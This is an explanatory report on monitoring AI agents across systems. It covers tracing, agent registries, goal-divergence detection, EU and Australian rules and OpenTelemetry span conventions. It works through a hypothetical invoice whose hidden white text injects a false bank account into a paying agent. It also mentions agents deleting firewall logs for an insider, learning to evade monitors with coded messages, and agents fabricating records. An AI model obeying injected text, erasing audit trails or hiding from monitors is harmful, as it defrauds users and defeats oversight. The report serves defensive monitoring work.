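# Monitoring AI agents across multiple systems: tracing, agent registries and the detection of actions that do not fit stated goals

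## Why are ordinary logs not enough when AI agents work across several systems?

Monitoring AI agents means collecting records of what they do and checking these for errors, misuse and attacks. Security teams have long done this for ordinary software, mostly with logs, in which each system records its events with their times and outcomes. This method works less well for agents because a single task can now pass through several AI models, companies and pieces of software, each of which keeps its own log.

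An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human direction. In most current agents the model is a large language model, which by itself can only take in and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, the software around it carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as new text.

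Most of the actions are tool calls, which are requests an agent makes to other software, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. An agent can also give part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent that it starts or instructs. The sub-agent runs its own loop, with its own model calls and tool calls, and may start further sub-agents. One sentence from a user can therefore set off dozens of operations that the user never sees.

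Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how agents connect to tools and data sources. A tool's owner puts it behind an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard and has permission can call it. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year. A2A is a standard for messages between independent agents, often with different owners. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) describe a restaurant manager's agent that uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock and A2A to order an ingredient from suppliers' agents.

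### One invoice, four logs

Suppose an employee asks their company's coordinating agent to pay one approved invoice of 18,400 euros. The coordinating agent does not have the invoice, so it messages the supplier's agent. That agent gets the invoice through a tool call to an MCP server in front of the supplier's document store and sends it back. The model in the coordinating agent reads the invoice, takes the bank account from it, and instructs a payment agent, run by a payment company on a third system, to send the money. The transfer goes out within a minute.

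Somebody has added a line to the document in white letters on a white background, giving a different account number and a note that it replaces the old one. Anyone who opens the document on a screen sees only the supplier's real account. When software converts the document to plain text, the colours are lost and the model receives both lines. The coordinating agent uses the new account, and the supplier never gets its money.

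Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview, which a recruitment system might obey. The NCSC suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that has real authority and that an outsider can persuade to use it.

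Each system in the invoice case keeps a log, and each log looks fine.

| Log | Who keeps it | Entries about this task | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | The employee's company | A request from the employee, a document from the supplier's agent, a payment instruction, a confirmation | The text that the model read, and the line that supplied the account number |
| Supplier's agent | The supplier | A request from a known customer's agent, a successful tool call, a reply with one file | The employee, and the payment |
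| MCP server | The supplier | A permitted call to fetch a document, one file sent | Everything before and after the call |
| Payment agent | The payment company | A valid instruction from a customer's agent, a transfer of 18,400 euros | The invoice, and the employee |

The coordinating agent's log is the most complete, but an ordinary log records only that a file arrived, usually with its name and size, not its contents. Even an investigator who found and opened the file would see the correct account.

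Some of the gaps are there by design. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists as a principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. This is good for privacy and security, but it also means an MCP server's log can only be partial. A2A has a similar restriction. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client gets a description card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. So the employee's company could not inspect the supplier's agent even if its security team wanted to.

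A chain like this is somewhat ahead of common practice. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few of the Australian companies they consulted were deliberately connecting agents to one another, apart from coding agents that start sub-agents. They note that agents already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. But the logging problem arises even without the whole chain, because one agent using two tools with different owners already produces three logs.

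### What an investigator cannot find out

When the supplier complains that nobody has paid, an investigator will want to know who asked for the payment, which agent made it, on whose authority, what input led to it, and whether it fitted the request. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) proposes a similar list, which adds whether the team can stop the agent but has no separate question about whether the action fitted the request. The missing question matters most in the invoice case, because every permission check gave the correct result.

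Ordinary applications rarely raise these questions, because a person logs in, the application attaches that login to whatever the person changes, and the answer is in one organisation's log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of agents in which every hop presents a valid identity but nothing links the last action back to the human's task. The paper calls this an attribution gap and argues that a call with this gap is more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it passes every formal check. The payment company in the example faces this gap, since it can prove that a customer's agent sent the instruction but cannot tell which employee, if any, wanted it.

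Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments. That is probably an overestimate, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine systems out of ten also falls outside the 28%. Even in such an organisation, though, the one untraceable system is enough to break the link between an action and its human sponsor.

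Reid and colleagues distinguish finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person responsible for that agent. An investigator may be unable to tell which agent caused the outcome because the relevant information is split across several agents' contexts. Or the investigator may identify the agent but find no one answerable for it, for example because several people's agents share one service account.

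The question about input is even harder to answer, because the origin of bad information tends to get lost as agents pass it on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a workspace. In mid-2025, one of four agents organising an event invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, told to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A file server's log would contain only a routine entry showing that an authorised agent had created a file.

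*EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks among agents in companies, reports the same pattern in recorded runs from several multi-agent frameworks. An error or a doubt goes unmentioned when one agent hands over to the next, and the next agent treats what it received as established fact. The auditor in that study was an AI agent, so the finding is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs. The invoice case fits the pattern because the payment agent receives the account number as a field in an instruction, with no sign that it came from a line of white text.

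Copying all the logs into one place and sorting the entries by time helps if only one task is running. If forty are running at once, a document request at 10:02 and a payment at 10:03 may belong to different tasks. Clocks and formats also differ between systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a mortgage application in which three agents separately check credit, income and property value, and a fourth makes the decision. Each agent's log satisfies its own compliance rules, but an investigator with all four logs still cannot reconstruct the decision, because the entries don't record which entries in other logs they depended on.

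Even records that researchers collect for study have this weakness. In each of the 100 recorded runs that *EAIR* examined, at least one step had no explicit recipient, and the study's rules forbade guessing the recipient from the order of the messages. Logs also expire, and Surapani and colleagues point out that all the intermediate logs must still exist and be searchable when the investigation begins. In the invoice case, two other companies decide how long to keep theirs.

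### The two scenarios from six cyber agencies

Government agencies have described the same failure in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Two of its scenarios, both hypothetical, directly concern logs.

In one scenario, an organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains access to everything the agent can reach. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs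 look legitimate because the attacker is acting under a trusted agent's identity, so the organisation takes longer to notice.

In the other scenario, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong even though there is no attacker. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the task, each within a narrow role. The logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, so nobody can determine which component or design choice caused the error, explain the outcome or assign responsibility.

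These failures need different fixes. Joining the logs would greatly help the organisation with the unexplained error. It would help the one with the hijacked procurement agent much less, because that agent's log may already be complete. That organisation needs a way to see that the approvals had nothing to do with the agent's job. The invoice case has both problems, because the attack produces valid log entries and the record is split into four pieces.

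### Tracing, registries and divergence detection

Tracing joins the records that separate systems keep of the same task. Engineers developed it for ordinary software that runs on many machines, and the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, describes it as a way to follow one request through a distributed system. Each system writes a span, which records one operation with its start, end and parent operation. An identifier travels with the request so that spans from different systems can be joined into one trace. In the invoice case, the trace would be a tree with the employee's request at the top and the document fetch and the payment beneath it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trace, which makes the steps available for inspection, from provenance, which also records which input an output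 came from and whether that input supported it. The tree would show that the document fetch came before the payment, but it would not by itself connect the account number to the white text.

A trace also contains names that may mean nothing to the reader. If the span for the transfer gives its actor as "agent-7f3a", the investigator needs an agent registry, the maintained list of an organisation's agents with the identity, owner, purpose and permissions of each. The investigator can use it to find out whom to contact and what the agent was allowed to do. The registry does not record what the agent actually did, so the investigator still needs the trace. Traces can also reveal agents that are missing from the registry.

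Someone still has to notice that the payment was wrong, preferably before the money is sent, but agents work faster than people can read. Divergence detection automatically compares an agent's actions with its stated goal, which can be the user's request, the agent's approved purpose or its own declared plan. A detector that watches only the payment agent would find no mismatch, because the agent was told to send 18,400 euros to a certain account and did so. The detector also needs the trace to find the employee's request and the registry to find each agent's purpose. Even so, the goal is often missing from the record. In *EAIR*, for example, 20 of the 100 runs did not include the text of the task.

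In the invoice case, even the employee's request isn't enough to reveal the mismatch. The employee asked for payment of an approved invoice without naming an account, and the agent paid an invoice, for the right amount, to an account given in the document. To catch the mismatch, the detector also needs to look up the account the company has on file for that supplier.

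## Who asks for this monitoring, and what exactly do they ask for?

Most official documents about monitoring AI agents contain advice that organisations are free to ignore. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires logs by law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk and not before December 2027. Government cyber agencies recommend much more, including agent registries and the detection of actions that do not fit an agent's stated goals. Industry standards bind only the companies that choose to adopt them.

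### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides the logging duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The systems must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

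The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. *Record-keeping*, a guide from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record and offers its own interpretation, for example that providers should be able to identify the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour.

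Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Deployers must keep them for at least six months too, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

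Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

Both storage duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which makes the duties less useful when a task involves more than one company. A deployer must keep its own agent's log, but Article 26 does not require it to obtain a supplier's log, and none of the three articles requires an identifier that would link the two.

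Article 25 may help a little. As amended, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to get logs from a tool's owner, but the requirement doesn't mention logs and exempts publicly available open-source tools.

### Which systems, and from when

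A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists the product laws, such as those on medical devices. The logging duties would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but not to the agents in the invoice case, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

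The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, citing late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

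The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. The exemption may end sooner for agents than for other products, because their makers often replace the underlying model, which could count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

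The logging duties for Annex I products may also become lighter. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit the requirements in a range of articles that includes 12 and 19.

The amendment names agentic AI only in a list of technology codes, which describe the kinds of system an independent assessment body is competent to assess. The codes add no logging duty. A new enforcement power, more relevant to investigators, lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary for checking the compliance of systems it supervises directly.

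The Act also has a kind of registry. Public authorities must not use a high-risk system if they find that it should be in an EU database but isn't. But the database lists systems, so a security team can't use it to see which agents are currently running in its own organisation.

### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, contains the most detailed requests. They have no legal force. The agencies call them "recommended best practices", and a disclaimer describes the material as general. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they would probably object to the arrangement in the invoice case whatever the logs showed.

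For tracing, the agencies ask developers and vendors to build in "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions". This goes further than the AI Act because the logs would cover messages between agents and combine them. The agencies don't define "unified", so a company could claim to comply by copying every message into one database, even if nothing showed which messages belonged to the same task. The agencies also don't explain who should hold the log if the agents have different owners, as in the invoice case.

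The agencies also want agents to show where key aspects of a response came from. If the coordinating agent had done this for the account number, an investigator would at least know that the number came from the text of the invoice.

The agencies also say operators should monitor "all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". Elsewhere they list what to monitor, including user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. In the invoice case, the most useful internal record would be the text the model read.

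The reasoning a model writes down is less dependable evidence because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it can differ from the strategy the model acts on. They still consider it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions.

Monitoring everything can make the results harder to use. The agencies themselves warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which it is hard to extract anything meaningful. They therefore ask for storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information, but leave each organisation to decide which information is critical.

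The registry advice is that developers should "maintain a trusted registry", which ties each agent's identity to an authorised role, and periodically reconcile it with the agents that are running. This works best together with the second recommendation, which is to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the registry.

Reconciliation compares the registry with a list of the agents that are running. If a running agent is not in the registry, someone needs to find out who started it. An entry with no running agent may be out of date. Reconciliation can miss a sub-agent that exists for only forty seconds, because it may start and stop between two comparisons. Denying access to unregistered agents avoids this problem, since the check happens when the agent makes a request. But it works only on systems that consult the registry. An old database that accepts any valid password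 will let in an unregistered agent that has one.

The rule is also harder to apply between companies. Read literally, it would require the supplier to turn away a customer's coordinating agent unless the supplier had registered it. The agencies don't discuss whether companies should register each other's agents. They do ask for expiry times and recorded chains of grants when agents delegate authority, which would help the payment company find out on whose authority an instruction was given.

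Two further items are requests for operators to use anomaly detection that flags "discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviours", and to watch for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications before execution".

These checks catch different problems, as one of the agencies' scenarios shows. An organisation has an agent that installs software patches and can write to any part of the file system. A malicious insider tells it to apply a security patch to all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. If the agent had first announced that it would delete the logs, the first check would find nothing, because its behaviour matched its stated intentions. The second check could stop it before it acted, because deleting logs is not part of an approved objective to install patches. If an agent instead announced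 only a patch and then copied customer records, its declared objective would pass the second check, and only the check of its behaviour would catch the copying.

Neither check would necessarily stop the false payment in the invoice case, because paying approved invoices is the coordinating agent's job. The agencies also advise operators to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, which would probably help more in this case. Those sources could include the company's own supplier records.

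### What Australia asks of its own agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has turned some of this into criteria for government bodies, in an agent addendum to the government's technical standard for AI. The addendum's monitoring statement contains one requirement ("must") and one recommendation ("should").

Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. This criterion has a long list of things that the monitoring "may include". Some come close to divergence detection, such as checking for goal drift and checking that an agent follows its rules and stays within its permitted scope. Others would help with tracing, such as monitoring the sequence of actions and the interactions between agents. The list also includes alerts for high processor use and slow responses. Every entry is optional, so an agency could argue that it met the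 criterion with a good performance dashboard and no check on goals.

Agencies should also set up a control tower, a central layer where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost, and whether they are secure and comply with regulations. This resembles a live registry combined with a monitoring system. Including "end-to-end observability" and audit trails is again optional.

The addendum has less legal force than its use of "must" suggests, because the Digital Transformation Agency describes it in the introduction as best-practice guidance that extends the existing standard. It addresses government agencies, so private companies have no duty to follow it. In the introduction, the agency also asks for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" to support human review and accountability. This matches the six cyber agencies' interest in internal processes and has the same weakness, since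 the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### What the multi-agent report adds

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the framework by Reid and colleagues, from the Gradient Institute, a research body. The department released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The framework is an analysis with no legal force, and it explicitly makes no policy recommendations. In several places it is more exact than the other documents.

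Reid and colleagues say a log of the whole chain should record each agent's actions, the handoffs between agents, changes of state, intermediate outputs and relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a failure. They also want a persistent ID for every running instance of an agent, not just for each type, because two identical sub-agents can do different things. Each ID should lead to a named owner who is accountable for the agent's configuration and behaviour.

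They also explain why a perfect log may not show who is to blame. The decisive step may be hard to pick out, or there may be none because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the second case, an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the whole group of agents. They propose assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner, so that it doesn't depend on finding one guilty agent afterwards.

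Perhaps the most useful addition is a way to test whether monitoring works. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed tasks, including what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take and how many handoffs the reviewers miss. In the invoice case, the test would quickly reveal that nobody could explain where the account number came from. A second test inserts known errors into the stream of requests for human approval and counts how many the reviewers catch, though neither test comes with a pass mark.

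If developers use a monitor's scores to train agents, they may unintentionally teach the agents to hide what the monitor looks for, possibly by sending coded messages. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using safety monitors' scores, or the content of messages between agents, in any training signal. The cyber agencies' monitoring list has no equivalent warning.

Finally, under the framework, the available controls depend on who governs the agents. A company that owns every agent in a system can impose common logging by itself, but when agents from several companies interact, each company has to rely on shared rules. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the government's summary of the research, describes a business's agent placing an order with a supplier's agent, much like the invoice case. It recommends agreeing on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before the agents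 start work. This is probably the most practical route for the employee's company, because a contract, unlike guidance, can oblige the supplier and the payment company to keep and share their logs.

### Drafts in the United States, and industry standards

Work in the United States is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on agent identity at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. It is a draft concept paper, so it places no duties on anyone. NIST (2026) released it in February and asked for comments on auditing and non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who took an action so that they can't later deny it.

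The project could address the gap that the payment company faces in the invoice case. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it would examine logging that links an action to the agent that took it and to the human who gave the agent its authority. It would adapt existing login and permission standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect instead of inventing new ones.

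Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). This November 2026 talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, was about that feedback and NIST's next steps.

NIST is also working on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular technologies. The proposed set includes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. These overlays could matter more in practice than the concept paper, because security teams that already use the NIST catalogue could add agents to their existing checks.

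Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and it is voluntary too.

Industry has also produced guidance. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, written by a community of software security specialists, ranks the main risks and puts agent goal hijack first, as in the invoice case. The six cyber agencies include the list in their further reading. They also recommend OWASP's work on generative AI for threat modelling, in which a team works out how an attacker might abuse a system before it goes live. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying agents, requires logging of the full execution chain, though this binds only companies that want the certificate.

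### Where the wording is vague

These documents set very few thresholds. The clearest is the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months, which doesn't address whether the logs are useful. The six cyber agencies want organisations to reconcile the registry "periodically", but don't specify how often. They also ask for flags when behaviour doesn't match intentions, but don't specify a detection rate or a limit on false alarms.

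The Act's three logging articles and the cyber agencies' monitoring advice also name no common format for traces, although technical standards for traces exist. Two companies could each follow the advice carefully and still be unable to combine their records.

The meaning of "goal" also varies. The cyber agencies refer to stated intentions in one item and approved specifications in another, and the Digital Transformation Agency refers to "set goals and pre-defined objectives". None of these is quite the same as the user's request, which an investigator in the invoice case would start from.

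Loose wording is defensible because agents change quickly and a scheduling assistant poses very different risks from a payment agent, so a fixed rule might soon be out of date or fit only one of them. The cyber agencies also describe the relevant standards as immature. But without tests of compliance, an auditor has little basis for telling an organisation that its monitoring is inadequate. Some of this may change before the EU duties apply, because the European Union has asked the Commission for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Those articles include the design of logs (Article 12) and the deployer's duties (Article 26), but not the provider's duty to keep logs (Article 19).

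| Document | Legal force | Tracing | Registry | Divergence detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; no shared identifier | EU database of high-risk systems, not of an organisation's running agents | Monitoring based on the provider's instructions; no comparison with a goal |
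| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents | Trusted registry, periodic reconciliation, no access for unlisted agents | Flags for mismatches between intentions and behaviour; check of objectives before execution |
| Agentic AI addendum, Digital Transformation Agency | Best-practice guidance for Australian government agencies, with "must" and "should" criteria | Sequence of actions and end-to-end observability, both optional | View of running agents through a control tower ("should") | Goal drift, as an optional part of mandatory monitoring |
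| *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid and colleagues | None; research for government | Log of the full execution chain, with a reconstruction test | Persistent ID for each agent instance, with a named owner | Review of reasoning and traces for signs of misalignment |
| Concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues | None; draft | Logs that link an action to an agent and a responsible human | Agent identities based on existing standards | Questions about preventing and limiting prompt injection |

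## What should be recorded at each step, and what does recording cost?

An organisation should record every model call, tool call and message between agents, with enough of the text to show why an agent acted. OpenTelemetry publishes a common format that covers most of this, but software that follows it leaves out the text by default, because prompts and documents are large and often private. In the invoice case, a default installation would record that a model read something and then ordered a payment, but not the white line with the false account number.

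### Spans and the steps they record

The unit of record is the span, which stores an operation's start, end, parent operation and attributes. Attributes are named fields, such as the model's name or the number of tokens it read. (A token is a piece of text, on average about four characters in English.) A span also has a kind, such as "client", which usually means a call to something outside the program, or "internal", which means work inside it.

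Spans exist only where someone has added code to create them, which engineers call instrumentation. This can take very little work. In an example from *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database company Greptime, one line of setup makes every call to OpenAI's models produce a span. But a payment tool that a company wrote for itself may have no ready-made instrumentation, so its developers may have to add the spans by hand.

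In the invoice case, the coordinating agent's own spans would form a small tree:

```
invoke_agent coordinating-agent
├── chat            the model decides to ask for the invoice
├── invoke_agent    request to the supplier's agent
├── chat            the model reads the invoice and picks an account
├── invoke_agent    instruction to the payment agent
└── chat            the model tells the employee that it has paid
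```

The names come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI, an agreed vocabulary for spans and their attributes. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

| Step | Operation name | Normally recorded, if available | Recorded only if someone switches it on |
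|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | `chat`, `generate_content` or `text_completion` | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages to the model, its reply, the tools on offer |
| Creation of an agent | `create_agent` | Agent's ID, name, version, description and model | The agent's standing instructions |
| Use of an agent, including a remote one | `invoke_agent` | The same, plus the conversation ID and token counts | Instructions, messages in and out |
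| Tool call | `execute_tool` | Tool's name and type, ID of the call | Arguments and result |
| Retrieval from a document collection | `retrieval` | ID of the data source | The search text, IDs and relevance scores of the documents found |

This vocabulary has no separate operation for a message to another agent. The closest match is `invoke_agent` with the kind "client", which OpenTelemetry recommends for an agent that runs in a different process from its caller. Calls to MCP servers have had their own conventions since version 1.39, which add the protocol's method name and session number.

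Agents also read and write memory, the notes they keep from one task to the next. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the AI company TrueFoundry, reports that the newest conventions also cover memory operations and planning. Recording memory operations helps investigators because memory can separate a cause from its effect by weeks. Suppose the coordinating agent had saved the false account number as the supplier's new details. Next month's payment would also go to the thief, and its trace would contain only a memory read, not the invoice with a white line. The investigator would need the record of the earlier memory write to find out where the number came from.

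### Required, conditional and opt-in attributes

OpenTelemetry's conventions require very little. In the version published before the June 2026 reorganisation, an `invoke_agent` span must include only the operation name and the provider. The agent's ID, name and version, the conversation ID and the model are required only under conditions such as "when available", so a framework that never gives its agents IDs can omit them and still comply.

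For `execute_tool`, the operation name is the only attribute that is always required. The tool's name is recommended, though Greptime notes that since version 1.41 it must also appear in the span's title. The arguments and result are opt-in. So a compliant record of a payment could include the payment tool's name and the time, but not the amount or the recipient.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes, has two omissions that particularly affect investigations. First, the attributes for model calls and tool calls do not include the agent's ID, so an investigator has to get it from the parent span. If that span is missing, the investigator can't tell which agent made the call. Second, the list has no generative AI attribute for the person who made the request or for the agent's owner, risk tier or stated goal. A company can add its own attributes for these, and probably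 should for a payment agent, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

### Are the conventions stable?

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the new repository was still marked "Development", which means that attribute names can change. Many older tutorials link to the previous page, which OpenTelemetry no longer maintains, according to the notice now posted there (*Moved*).

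Version 1.41, the last numbered version before the move, added an operation for workflows that follow a fixed path, a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning, and separate treatment for remote and local agents. The new repository adds the memory and planning operations.

Renaming attributes is a nuisance for people who run dashboards and a more serious problem for security. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A security rule that still searches for the old name finds nothing in new records, and this looks the same as having nothing to detect. Both names may be in use at once, because OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation to keep producing the old format unless the user chooses the new one.

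The setting that turns on text recording seems to have changed as well. In May 2026 Greptime described setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` to "true". Holloran describes `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, which can record content nowhere, on spans, in separate events, or in both. A team that copies a setting from an old guide may believe it is recording prompts when it isn't. The simplest check is to run one harmless task and look for its text in the trace.

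Even so, adopting the conventions now is reasonable. Greptime considers the core concepts settled, although it sells a product built around them. Large suppliers already use the format. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers export OpenTelemetry traces from its models and managed agents to their own monitoring tools. This helps customers monitor agents that run on a provider's servers, where they usually can't install instrumentation.

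### One span from the invoice case

The most informative span in the coordinating agent's tree is the second model call, in which the model reads the invoice and picks an account. With invented values, it might look like this:

| Field | Value | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `chat example-model-4` | |
| Kind | Client | |
| Parent | `invoke_agent coordinating-agent` | |
| Start and end | 10:02:41.2 to 10:02:44.0 | |
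| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `example-provider` | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | `example-model-4` | Conditional |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv-8812` | Conditional |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | `example-model-4-2026-10` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `tool_calls` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 2,900 | Recommended |
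| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 70 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The employee's request and the text of the invoice, with both account numbers | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | An instruction to pay 18,400 euros to the second account | Opt-in |

Without the last two rows, this span would look the same as one for an invoice with no hidden line. The hidden line might add thirty tokens to the input count, too few for anyone to notice.

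With those rows, the investigator sees that two account numbers went in and the second came out. The recorded text doesn't show that the second number was invisible on the page, so the investigator has to compare the text with the original file. The company should therefore keep that file too, or at least a digital fingerprint that proves which version the agent received.

A team can easily trace a coding assistant without recording the text it handles. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains how to export traces from the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor. One setting turns on telemetry and a second adds the content. With only the first on, the trace contains model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments.

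Content can also be recorded in separate events, which can be stored apart from the trace under different access rules. This helps protect privacy, but Wang notes that support for these events still varies by programming language, so an organisation whose agents use several languages may get text from some agents and not others.

### What recorded reasoning can show

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a count of the tokens used for this reasoning, but Wang points out that spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. An investigator might learn that the model used 400 tokens to think about the invoice, but not what it wrote. AgentTrace, a logging schema from researchers, does include records of an agent's reasoning steps.

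Such a record could solve the invoice case quickly. If the model had written "the note says this account replaces the old one, so I will use it", the investigator would know within minutes which line to look for. A written reason is most useful as a lead that other records can confirm.

Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can differ from its actual strategy. The reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence that something did *not* influence the model than that something did. If it mentioned only "the account on the invoice", the investigator could not conclude that the white line had no effect.

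A better test is to run the model call again with the white line removed. If the model now picks the real account consistently over several runs, the line was almost certainly the cause. This test needs the full input, the exact model version and the settings of the original call, such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The conventions have attributes for all of these. The provider must also still offer that model version, which is one reason to investigate soon. A team with a limited budget should probably store complete inputs before it stores reasoning, because reasoning alone is not enough to run this test.

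### How much data does one task produce?

Greptime's example of a model-call span is roughly half a kilobyte in readable form, before identifiers and exact times are added, so one kilobyte is a fair estimate for a complete span without message text. The six spans in the coordinating agent's tree would take about 6 kilobytes.

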